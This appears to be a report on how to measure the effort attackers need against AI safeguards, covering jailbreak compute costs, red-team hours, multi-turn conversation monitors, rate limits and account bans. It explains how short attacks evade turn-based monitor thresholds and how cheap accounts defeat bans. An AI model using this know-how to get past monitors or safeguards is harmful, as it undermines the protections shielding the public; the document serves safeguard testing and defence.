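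A risk-compute curve shows the results, with the average computation used per harmful request so far on the horizontal axis and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded on the vertical axis. Once the attack succeeds on a request, it sends no more queries for that request, so later queries add less to the average. Suppose an attack uses 3 trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs) per query and succeeds on 30 of 100 requests at the first query. The curve starts at 3 TFLOPs and 30% risk. The second query goes only to the other 70 requests, so it adds 2.1 TFLOPs to the average. If the attack succeeds on 25 of them, the curve reaches 55% risk at 5.1 TFLOPs.

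The main summary figure is the amount of computation at which the curve first reaches 50% risk, and it can reverse a ranking based on attack success rates. Against Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, an attack that uses a second model to rewrite prompts succeeded on 97% of requests within ten queries, and one that uses fixed templates succeeded on 94%. But the template attack reached 50% risk after 22.8 TFLOPs, compared with 38.9 for the rewriting attack. An attack that needs access to the model's internal parameters took 399.7 TFLOPs. Reporting only the number of queries would have meant assuming that a step of each attack takes the same amount of computation.

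Ehghaghi and colleagues found that more safety training doesn't always increase the compute an attack needs. They tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, two of the three attacks never reached 50% risk within ten queries. After each of the two later stages, all three did, and the compute needed for the least demanding attack fell from 52.4 TFLOPs to 40.9 and then 25.7. The finished model that people download is therefore easier to attack than an intermediate version.

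Against a version of Qwen3-4B, another small model, with extra safety training, the rewriting attack cost about 40% more, but the success rate of the attack that uses internal parameters rose from 36% to 67%. Costs varied up to fivefold between categories of harm within one model, so a model-wide average can hide a category that costs much less to attack. Attackers may be able to reduce their costs by developing an attack on an open model they control and then using it on another model, though this succeeded on only 15% of requests in the transfer test.

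Larger models took more computation to break. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed by 2.8 for the template attack and by 20 for the attack on internal parameters. But the formula for computation scales with the number of parameters, and the larger model has 14 times as many, so much of the twentyfold increase comes from running a larger model and less comes from greater resistance to attack.

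That is the main weakness of computation as a measure for hosted services, where the attacker pays for tokens at whatever price the provider sets, rather than for the provider's computation. The experiments also stopped at ten queries and at models of 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An infinite value in the paper means that the attack didn't reach 50% in ten queries, so it is another null result that gives only a lower bound.

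The computation needed for a given task can also fall as the software around a model improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that reached the same score on hacking exercises with about 13% of the tokens after the institute improved this software. If attack software improves as quickly, an effort assumption stated in tokens could go out of date even if the safeguard and the model stay the same.

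### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Time is easy to understand, and it includes the thinking that dollars and FLOPs leave out. However, it can combine different kinds of work. AISI explains that its 10-minute result came from finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the result that took more than seven hours required a new jailbreak, so part of the fortyfold difference comes from the kind of work involved.

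The time an attack takes also depends heavily on the kind of harm. Davies says that attacking the same model took his team about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that quotes only the figure for its best-defended domain can therefore truthfully report a time 30 times the one for most other misuse. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

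More recent results come from cybersecurity. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. Some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also took only hours. The seven hours for biology in 2025 and the six for hacking in 2026 don't show a trend, because the domains, the models and probably the testers' skills differ.

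FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June, and found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 variants. OpenAI had updated the safeguards since AISI's test, which may explain some of the difference. But AISI's experts could also adapt their approach to the system's reactions, while FAR.AI's variants did not adapt. Someone who saw only one of the results would conclude either that GPT-5.5 was very hard to break (FAR.AI) or that breaking it took less than a working day (AISI).

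Hours are harder to interpret when a program does the searching. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours writing a search program. Each new target then takes half an hour to set up, after which the program runs for ten hours on 50 machines. The time to jailbreak the first target could correctly be reported as 40.5 hours of human work, ten hours of waiting or 500 machine-hours. Each later target takes only half an hour of human work. These figures matter to different safeguards. The ten hours matter when human reviewers need a day to respond, and the 500 machine-hours matter when estimating the attacker's computing bill. The half-hour matters most for safeguards that rely on attackers getting tired.

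AISI's own automated attack fits this pattern. It took months of research at the start, then little human effort for each jailbreak. OpenAI has searched on a much larger scale, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 automatically so that it could fix them. That is about 80 years on one chip, or three days on 10,000 chips. The figure isn't an estimate of the effort an attacker would need, because OpenAI wanted to find as many jailbreaks as it could and an attacker can stop at one.

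A test report should therefore state separately how long people worked, how long they waited and how long machines ran, and which of these the next attacker would have to repeat. Most such reports still leave out novices. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one, which is plausible, but it gives no measurement of the difference.

### Judged ease

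Some parts of effort are difficult to measure, such as how likely an attacker is to come across a technique. Anthropic's draft framework for cyber jailbreaks has assessors score these parts by judgement. They score a jailbreak on four scales and add the results to place it in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Two of the scales cover what the attacker gains, meaning how far the output goes beyond tools the attacker already has and how many different tasks the jailbreak works on.

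The other two scales measure effort. "Ease of weaponization" covers the work between knowing a technique and having a running attack. The score is higher when the model does more of that work and the user needs less skill with language models. "Discoverability" covers how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. The two scales resemble the smartcard evaluators' division between repeating an attack and finding it. However, smartcard evaluators assume that attackers share what they find, while Anthropic gives credit for secrecy.

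Suppose a jailbreak takes a skilled user an afternoon to apply, and somebody builds a program that applies it automatically. Building the program raises only the weaponization score. Posting it online raises the discoverability score as well. FAR.AI's method would give the same dollar figure before and after the program is posted, because it assumes that the attacker already has the software.

The scores have no units, which limits their use in a safety claim. Nobody can compare a weaponization score with an attacker's budget of $5,000 and one month. Adding the scores also hides differences that need different responses. A powerful jailbreak that only its discoverer knows may get the same total as a weaker one that is already public. Assessors are allowed to raise the final rating above the total, for example when there is no quick way to patch the jailbreak, but not to lower it.

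The ratings go out of date even if the jailbreak doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with an imagined jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing and its rating would drop to CJS-0.

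### Who does the attacking

FAR.AI's study also tests how much the choice of attacker matters. The random variants and the red-teamer's variants used the same techniques on the same goals. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 1.8% compared with 46%. Knowing what tends to work multiplied the success rate by about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini. The raw counts understate the red-teamer's advantage because the red-teamer supplied only half as many variants.

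The red-teamer might have done even better with more freedom, because they had to spread the variants evenly over 23 core techniques and didn't tailor them to any model or domain. The expert variants mostly succeeded in the same places as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains. A low-effort random search seems decent for finding where a model is weak, but poor for estimating how much effort a skilled person would need to exploit the weakness. Neither search found anything against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so experience in combining known techniques made no difference there.

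Preparing for a specific monitor can matter as much as general skill. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that one monitor's miss rate on simulated harmful behaviour by AI agents rose from under 1% to as much as 23% when attacks were better prepared. The paper concludes that testing with only basic attacks may give false confidence, and that anyone who treats a miss rate as evidence about real use needs a separate argument that the test attacks are informative about real ones.

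Effort assumptions need the same kind of argument. If Pellbrook claims that a person working alone with $5,000 and one month will fail, the most direct test is to recruit such people, give them the money, the month and ordinary accounts, and leave the bans on. They should be free to adapt to what they see and use any software a real attacker could get. Pellbrook should also test a more skilled attacker with a larger budget. If that attacker succeeds at $6,000, the claim may still be true, but a small fall in the price of accounts or tokens could make it false.

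When only a few testers try an attack, their failure says little about whether others would succeed. If ten people try independently and all fail, up to 26% of similar people might succeed, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. For one person the limit is 95%, so a single failure rules out very little. Many published hours-to-jailbreak figures come from one team's attempt on one model, so they show that the jailbreak can be done in that time, but not how long it usually takes.

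## Testing conversation monitors against shorter attacks

Pellbrook's conversation monitor starts working at the tenth turn because the company assumes that nobody gets a correct harmful answer sooner. Few real monitors have such an explicit cut-off, but many gather evidence so gradually that they effectively have one. Testing them only on long attacks won't reveal this cut-off.

### How monitors gather evidence over turns

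The simplest conversation monitor keeps a running score. It adds points for anything suspicious in each turn and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If every turn of an attack adds 0.2 and the threshold is 1.0, the alarm comes at the fifth turn. If somebody gets the same answer in three turns, the total reaches only 0.6 and the monitor raises no alarm, however harmful the answer is.

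Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch the three-turn version, but it would also flag every harmless conversation in which three turns each add 0.2. Because the total never falls, the monitor can also flag harmless conversations just for being long. One that adds 0.02 a turn sets off the original alarm at turn 50.

Averaging the scores across turns removes that problem but ignores persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there is one message or twenty. Corll's formula instead takes the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, plus some bonuses. Four matching messages at 0.5 then score 0.95, above the blocking threshold of 0.7. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations.

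This formula also depends on length, though less obviously. One message scored 0.5 in a two-message conversation gives 0.725, so the service blocks it. The same message in a four-message conversation gives 0.61 and gets through. The bonus for rising suspicion requires at least three turns, and the bonus for repeating nearly the same message requires four. The real conversations in Corll's test all had at least three user messages, so the 1.2% figure doesn't cover the shortest conversations, where a single suspicious message raises the score most.

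Other monitors look for trends. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combine three signals. One compares a summary of the conversation so far with the user's opening request, another adds up the sensitive facts the model has disclosed, and the third measures whether the model has been refusing less often over recent turns. The third uses a six-turn window by default, and by their analysis it can't react until at least six turns after refusals start to decline. A five-turn attack would be over before this signal could respond. Mishra et al. set the default warning thresholds on simulated attacks that succeed by turn 25.

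*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that scores each new message from 1 to 5 and adds to the score if earlier turns looked malicious. It applies an extra penalty when the score hasn't fallen for three turns in a row. Any score above 3.5 triggers a refusal, so the defence can refuse a blatant first message before there is a trend to detect.

Some monitors learn how to use the conversation history instead of following a formula. *DeepContext* (2026) describes one that keeps a numerical record of the user's apparent intent and updates it after each message. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, which learns to stop a conversation at the earliest turn where the proposed reply would give the user enough to do harm. Neither design has a built-in minimum length, but either could learn one if all the attacks in its training data are long.

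### What shorter attacks do to the evidence

Wei, Lee and Erichson reported in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026) that, across 111 successful five-turn attacks, an average of 51% of an attack's queries were enough to recover its result. They caution that the attacker may still have needed the dropped turns to find the attack. A monitor that takes several turns to detect an attack might therefore catch the person who discovers it but miss those who reuse the shorter version.

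At a ratio of 0.51, a five-turn attack shrinks to two or three turns, too short for the running-score monitor with a threshold of 1.0 to detect. The study only included attacks of up to five turns, so we don't know whether a 30-turn attack would shrink to 15. But some successful attacks are already short. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, attacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with an automated method that builds up context gradually. The 149 successful conversations had a median of three user turns. A monitor that can't react before the fifth turn would miss at least half of them.

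Shortening an attack could make it easier to detect. If the dropped turns were innocent preliminaries, the remaining ones may look more suspicious to a monitor that scores the content of each turn. Ma and colleagues' results make this plausible. Against one automated attack of up to seven turns, their defence made 74% of its first refusals by the second turn on one model and 91% on another. Wei and colleagues didn't test their shortened attacks against a monitor, so the effect on detection still needs to be measured.

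Wei and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs to learn from whole conversations. TurnGate's training normally rewards each decision to pass or block according to what happens at that turn and at every later one. When they retrained it using only the reward from the current turn, it scored 0.661, nearly as high as the normal version's 0.664. The score combines how often the monitor leaves harmless conversations alone with how close to the right turn it blocks harmful ones. Training on later rewards had seemed to help more when both versions used TurnGate's original threshold, but most of the difference disappeared once each version had its own.

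The result suggests that a monitor can learn to judge a turn without being told how the conversation ends. It doesn't show that a monitor can ignore history, because both versions still read the whole dialogue before each decision. Neither version was very accurate. The one trained on current-turn rewards missed 22% of the harmful conversations, blocked another 38% too early and stopped about 24% of the harmless ones. The other version's figures were within two percentage points.

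### What a monitor misses when it reads only part

A turn can contain ten words or ten thousand, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much text a monitor has to read. To save time and money, an operator may have the monitor read only the most recent part of a conversation. Doing so adds the effort assumption that an attacker can't easily get a harmful answer while keeping the evidence outside the part the monitor reads.

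Suppose a service has conversations of 128 turns, and each turn's message and reply total 500 tokens, so a full conversation contains 64,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each turn processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 128), or about 4.1 million tokens. That costs 62 cents at $0.15 per million input tokens, the price Mishra and colleagues give for the small OpenAI model they used as a judge. Reading only the latest 4,000 tokens each time costs about 7 cents, but at the last turn the monitor reads just 6% of the conversation.

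Rereading an eight-turn conversation on the same service in full after every turn costs about a quarter of a cent. The total grows roughly with the square of the length, so a conversation 16 times as long costs about 230 times as much. The short conversations that slow monitors miss are cheap to read in full, so a service could do that for them and apply limits only to long ones.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. Mishra and colleagues found that computing their three signals on an ordinary processor took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, 407 at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128. Ma and colleagues' defence adds 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, and reading the history takes up 63% to 78% of that time. This would add five to seven minutes to a 20-turn conversation. A large provider has faster hardware, but few users would accept even a fraction of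 that delay.

Corll doesn't use language models because they add fees and 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request. Matching text patterns is nearly instant but doesn't account for meaning. Corll's formula caught none of the attacks in two sets that used innocent wording or social engineering.

Scoring more of the conversation at once doesn't always help, either. Sheta and Masoudi tested a detector that checks whether a user's text pushes a model's internal parameters in the direction typical of unsafe requests. They measured the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, where 50% is no better than guessing. On 537 attacks written by people, that chance was 81% when the detector scored each user message separately and 74% when it scored all of them together. They attribute the drop to harmless turns diluting the signal. With Qwen2.5 7B, the order reversed,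 with 56% for separate messages and 59% for the full history, so operators have to test both methods on the model they use.

The same detector reads only the user's messages, and it did no better than chance on the 149 automated attacks. When it scored three messages at a time, its result fell to 31%, which means that it usually rated harmless conversations as more suspicious than the attacks. Sheta and Masoudi attribute much of this to the detector not seeing the model's replies, because in these attacks the model usually writes the unsafe content while the user's messages stay neutral. A list of a monitor's assumptions should therefore record whose messages it reads as well as how many.

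### Comparing matched conversations at several lengths

Many test sets can't show whether a monitor relies on conversation length, because their attacks and comparison conversations differ in length. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score.

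Mishra and colleagues built an alternative test set in which every conversation has eight user turns and each attack has a harmless twin on the same topic, so counting turns can't distinguish them. A simple weighted sum of their three signals ranked an attack above a harmless conversation only 60% of the time. At the threshold that caught 90% of attacks in a separate calibration set, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. A trained version ranked them correctly 99% of the time and flagged under 1% of the harmless twins. Because the test set has no shorter conversations, these results don't show how well either version would detect a three-turn attack.

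Short conversations belong in the tests because attackers may use them. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) correctly warns that short conversations give limited evidence of how risk develops, and that unequal lengths can create a false link between length and danger. The remedy is to match the lengths of safe and dangerous conversations while keeping the short ones.

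A test for Pellbrook could start with harmful conversations that reach the same result in 3, 10 and 30 turns. Testers should confirm that each short version gets the harmful answer, because letting a failed attack through should not count as a miss. Each conversation also needs a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with the same number of turns and about as many tokens. Pellbrook should set the monitor's threshold beforehand, using other conversations, and report the detection rate and false block rate separately for each length.

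Suppose Pellbrook switches its monitor on from the first turn and gets these invented results:

| Length | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 8 of 100 (8%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 10 turns | 240 of 300 (80%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 30 turns | 588 of 600 (98%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| All lengths pooled | 836 of 1,000 (84%) | 131 of 3,000 (4%) |

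The pooled figures make the monitor look better than it is. Its 84% detection rate reflects a test in which 60% of the harmful conversations were long, but it detects the three-turn version of the attack only 8% of the time. It also blocks long harmless conversations at three times the pooled false-positive rate.

Splitting the results by length leaves fewer conversations in each row, which makes the rates less certain. If a monitor catches 8 of 100 attacks, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 harmless conversations of a given length, with none blocked, to support a claim that the false block rate at that length is below 1%.

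The harmless conversations also need to include real ones. Sheta and Masoudi chose a threshold using harmless conversations written by a language model. It flagged 8.7% of those conversations, but 90.9% of 2,000 real ones. Length and realism probably both contributed, because the artificial conversations were polished and mostly two turns long, while the researchers had matched the real ones to the human-written attacks by number of turns. Scoring separate messages beat scoring the full history even for conversations of seven or more user turns, by 86% to 74%. This result is a reason not to switch to full-history scoring just because a conversation is long, at least on that model.

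Testers should measure detection and false block rates at the threshold the service will use, because a monitor can rank every attack above every harmless conversation and still block both. One version of Mishra and colleagues' trained monitor ranked them this way, but every harmless conversation also scored above its threshold.

Testers could adapt material from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). The benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, with harmless counterparts and versions in which the model refuses partway through. The paper reports how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging under 10% of harmless conversations. It also reports the turn of the first flag. All 17 monitor set-ups tested were poor at flagging divided tasks between the first harmful step and the last. Pellbrook's testers should also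 record the turn of the first flag, because a flag after the final answer counts as a detection in the table but comes too late to stop the attack.

Refuting Pellbrook's original assumption is easier than filling in the table, because one confirmed harmful answer in fewer than ten turns is enough. The company's safety claim doesn't depend on the conversation monitor, but after such a result Pellbrook could no longer count the monitor as extra protection against anyone who knows the shorter attack.

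### Repairs and what they cost ordinary users

The most direct fix is to score a conversation by its content, regardless of how many turns it has. Suppose an attack consists of three important requests and two turns of small talk. If each important request adds 0.35 and small talk adds nothing, the attack scores 1.05 with or without the small talk, so both the five-turn and three-turn versions trigger an alarm set at 1.0.

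*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), reports evidence from controlled experiments that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organises a harmful aim across turns than on the amount of context or the number of queries. A monitor's performance seems to depend less on the order of turns than on their content. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the conversation history before their defence analysed it, the attack success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

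The drawback is that honest users can be refused when their questions resemble an attacker's. A chemistry teacher might ask the same three questions and reach 1.05 just as fast. Ma and colleagues traced most of their false refusals to the part of their defence that scores single messages, which reacted to words such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. After they adjusted that part's instructions, one model refused 12.4% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts with the defence and 9.6% without it.

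Sheta and Masoudi recommend thresholds that depend on conversation length. Pellbrook could lower its threshold for three-turn conversations until it blocks 1% of harmless ones, up from 0.1%, and raise it for 30-turn conversations, where it now blocks 12% of harmless ones. This would catch more short attacks and fewer long ones. It would also shift some of the mistaken blocks to people with quick questions, who may be the majority of users.

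Another fix is to check each reply as well as the history, which helps when the user's messages look innocent. Removing the reply check from Ma and colleagues' defence raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 17.1% in one test. However, their check runs after the user has received the reply and affects only the next turn, which is too late if that reply completed the harmful task. To stop short attacks, monitors therefore need to check replies before delivery, as in TurnGate or in *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which withholds a finished reply that looks harmful.

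Checking answers before delivery makes every user wait, but a monitor that works while the model is still writing can shorten the wait. According to *AERIC* (2026), one such monitor had stopped 68% of harmful answers by the 64th token in one test, compared with 7% to 20% for three existing monitors. But its threshold allowed it to stop up to 10% of safe answers in the calibration data, which is far too many for a general chat service.

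Once Ma and colleagues' defence refuses a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation, which also affects ordinary users when the first refusal is a mistake. Without this rule, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. They measured false refusals on single prompts, so their results can't show how much the rule would disrupt someone in the middle of a long piece of work. If each harmless turn independently has a 1% chance of a false refusal, a three-turn conversation has a 3% chance of ending early and a 20-turn conversation has an 18% chance.

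Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for general-purpose services. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the service first ask what the user is trying to do, then add checks or switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk persists. This is less likely to cut off the chemistry teacher, but each step gives an attacker another turn. In a three-turn attack there may be time for only one step, so the service should hold back the questionable reply while it asks. An attacker can still abandon the conversation and start a new one, and a monitor that keeps no record of a user's earlier conversations won't connect the two.

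## Testing rate limits and bans against many tries

Even a classifier that stops 999 out of 1,000 tries won't protect a service from an attacker who can keep starting new conversations, unless something else limits the number of tries. Rate limits and bans are meant to do that, and testers can calculate fairly exactly how much protection each one adds.

### How success builds up over repeated tries

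Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and no try affects any other. As with FAR.AI's random variants, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 5% after 50 tries, 63% after 1,000, 95% after 3,000 and over 99% after 5,000. The 3,000 figure also follows from the rule of three, since an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance.

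When the attacker's overall chance of success is small, it is roughly p × N. Making the classifier ten times harder to beat therefore helps about as much as cutting the number of tries to a tenth. To keep the attacker's chance below 1% at p = 0.001, the service would have to stop the attacker after ten tries.

Limiting each person's tries doesn't limit the total number of tries across all attackers. If bans stop each attacker after 50 tries, and each has a 4.9% chance of succeeding by then, about 49 out of 1,000 attackers will still succeed. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, the 951 who failed no longer need to find their own.

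Repeating a request can work even for an unskilled attacker, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. A second language model judged that half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. A cruder check that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes.

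Judging errors build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly passes one failed answer in 1,000, a test of 1,000 failed tries has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success. For *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), people checked 500 answers from a small open model. They found that only 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. Someone should read every answer judged a success before it goes into a report.

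### Why real tries don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed on 1% of tries and the other half never do. The average is 0.5%, so the formula predicts that 99% of requests will succeed within 1,000 tries each. The real figure is 50%, because more tries don't help with the second half.

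In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derived how success grows with more tries when the chance of success per try varies across requests. For example, if that chance, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N tries is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 1/(N + 1). That share is 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. This is polynomial growth, where each tenfold drop in the remaining share takes about ten times as many tries.

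Now suppose a stronger attack gives every request at least a 10% chance of succeeding per try. The surviving share becomes 0.9ᴺ/(N + 1), which is 4% after 9 tries and about 3 in 10 million after 99. The share now falls exponentially because each extra try removes at least a tenth of the remaining requests.

For large N, their general formula for the surviving share is

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C is a constant. The exponent ν is small when many requests are close to the safest level, and μ depends on how often even the safest request fails. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the polynomial part remains. In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues saw polynomial growth for plain repeated requests and exponential growth when they added attack text optimised to break the model. A stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed roughly polynomial even under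 attack.

Biroli disputes part of this. In tests of up to 10,000 tries per request on small open models, the exponent kept rising instead of settling at a fixed value. Biroli also argues that the exponential phase may come from the size of the test set, because once only the hardest of 400 requests is still unbroken, the curve has to follow the simple formula for that one request. This seems a fair objection to claims about models in general. But a real attacker also has a finite list, such as the 40 answers needed for the project in Pellbrook's safety claim, and the hardest item may decide whether the project succeeds.

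If requests differ but each one's chance of success stays fixed across tries, the simple formula with an average p can only overstate the attacker's success. Adaptive attacks have the opposite effect, because p rises as the attacker learns. Early failures may therefore give false comfort. How much learning helps depends on the attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of one automated attack's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, and that few new ones came by the third. AISI's automated attack on classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries to build up to one jailbreak.

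Running every try is expensive, so testers may want to extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted success after 1,000 tries from 100 samples. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Biroli's model was more accurate than this method when extrapolating to 10,000 tries. Both methods assume that the attacker keeps drawing random variations of the same kind, so neither covers adaptive attacks.

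### What a rate limit buys

Under a rate limit, an attacker who needs more tries must take more days or use more accounts. If each account may make L requests a day and the attacker has A accounts, N tries take N/(L × A) days. With a limit of 50 requests a day, 1,000 tries take 20 days on one account and half a day on 40 accounts.

| Tries | One account | 40 accounts | Accounts needed to finish in 30 days |
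|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 days | half a day | 1 |
| 5,000 | 100 days | 2.5 days | 4 |
| 660,000 | 36 years | 330 days | 440 |
| 800,000 | 44 years | 400 days | 534 |

The last two rows match a real test. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers for about $330, using about 660,000 queries, and OpenAI's for about $210, using about 800,000. The accounts used were exempt from bans, at least in OpenAI's case. Experts had spent months developing the attack, and both companies have since responded.

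Before that, more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers. This was good evidence about attacks people search for by hand, but it didn't measure how much a program would need to spend on queries.

At a limit of 50 queries a day, this attack would have taken about 36 years on one account. With 440 accounts at $1 each, the attacker could finish in a month for an extra $440, which is more than the query fees but still affordable. An attack that needs each result before sending the next query can also rotate through accounts. At one second per query, 660,000 queries in a row take about eight days, which fits within that month.

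Recent campaigns against Anthropic have used accounts both heavily and lightly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes companies that used fake accounts for unauthorized distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, about 850 per account. With a limit of 50 per account per day, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts to sustain that peak. Another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Moonshot AI, sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, so the same limit wouldn't have affected the campaign but would have annoyed many honest heavy users.

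Anthropic also caught one company testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's private reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those in a larger campaign. One account limited to 50 requests a day would have needed eight months to run the test, while a network of 3,500 accounts could finish it with fewer than four requests each.

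### When bans make up most of the cost

Suppose a service charges $0.0005 a query, about what AISI paid to attack Anthropic's classifiers, and closes an account after ten flags. A search of 500,000 queries costs $250 in query fees. If the classifier flags half of them, the attacker gets 250,000 flags and loses 25,000 accounts, which cost $25,000 at $1 each.

The fees are only 1% of the total, so a red team that reports a cost of $250 from accounts exempt from bans has left out nearly everything that makes the attack expensive. But a company that claims the attack costs $25,000 relies on two numbers outside that test, the flag rate and the price of an account. In general,

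total cost = N × (c + f × a / b)

where c is the fee per query, f the share of queries flagged, a the price of an account and b the number of flags that closes it.

| Share of queries flagged | Accounts used up | Total at $0.10 per account | At $1 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 | $2,750 | $25,250 | $125,250 |
| 5% | 2,500 | $500 | $2,750 | $12,750 |
| 0.5% | 250 | $275 | $500 | $1,500 |

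The same search can therefore cost from $275 to $125,250. Cutting the flag rate by 90% saves the attacker exactly as much as finding accounts that are 90% cheaper.

As on Pellbrook's service, a high flag rate makes a rate limit irrelevant. If 50% of an attacker's queries are flagged, an account lasts about 20 queries, well short of a limit of 50 a day. If only 0.5% are flagged, it lasts about 2,000 queries, which take 40 days under the limit. At that rate the ban hardly hinders the attacker, but because of the rate limit they must either wait 40 days or buy more accounts.

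Published prices suggest that a dollar per account may be too high for a service that asks only for a phone number. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. At those prices, 25,000 verifications would cost from $2,000 in Russia to $123,250 in Japan.

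Those prices cover many kinds of online platform, and they include only the phone check. An AI service may also require a payment card, and some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big seller and over 90% with another. If a seller charges 26 cents per attempt, including failures, and 21% of attempts work, each successful verification costs $1.24 on average. A company should therefore buy accounts for its own service, or find out what they sell for, instead of copying a figure from a general index.

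Stricter bans also harm honest users. Someone who sends 50 messages a day with a false block rate of 0.1% collects ten false flags in about 200 days, so a service has to let flags expire or it will eventually ban regular users. A biology teacher whose questions trigger false flags 2% of the time would reach ten in ten days at the same volume. False flags, like successful attacks, are concentrated in particular kinds of request, so an average rate understates the effect on people who often make those requests.

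Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but under 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, since many people probably never appeal.

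A rising number of bans is ambiguous evidence about attacker effort. It could mean Anthropic has got better at finding abusive accounts, or that attackers can replace banned accounts so easily that each attacker now uses many more. The ban totals also combine all kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so nobody can use them to calculate a flag rate for jailbreak searches.

### Testing bans separately from classifiers

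*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) recommends two evaluations to account for bans without cutting short the search for jailbreaks. In the main one, testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. Testers who want a good score therefore still have a reason to avoid being flagged.

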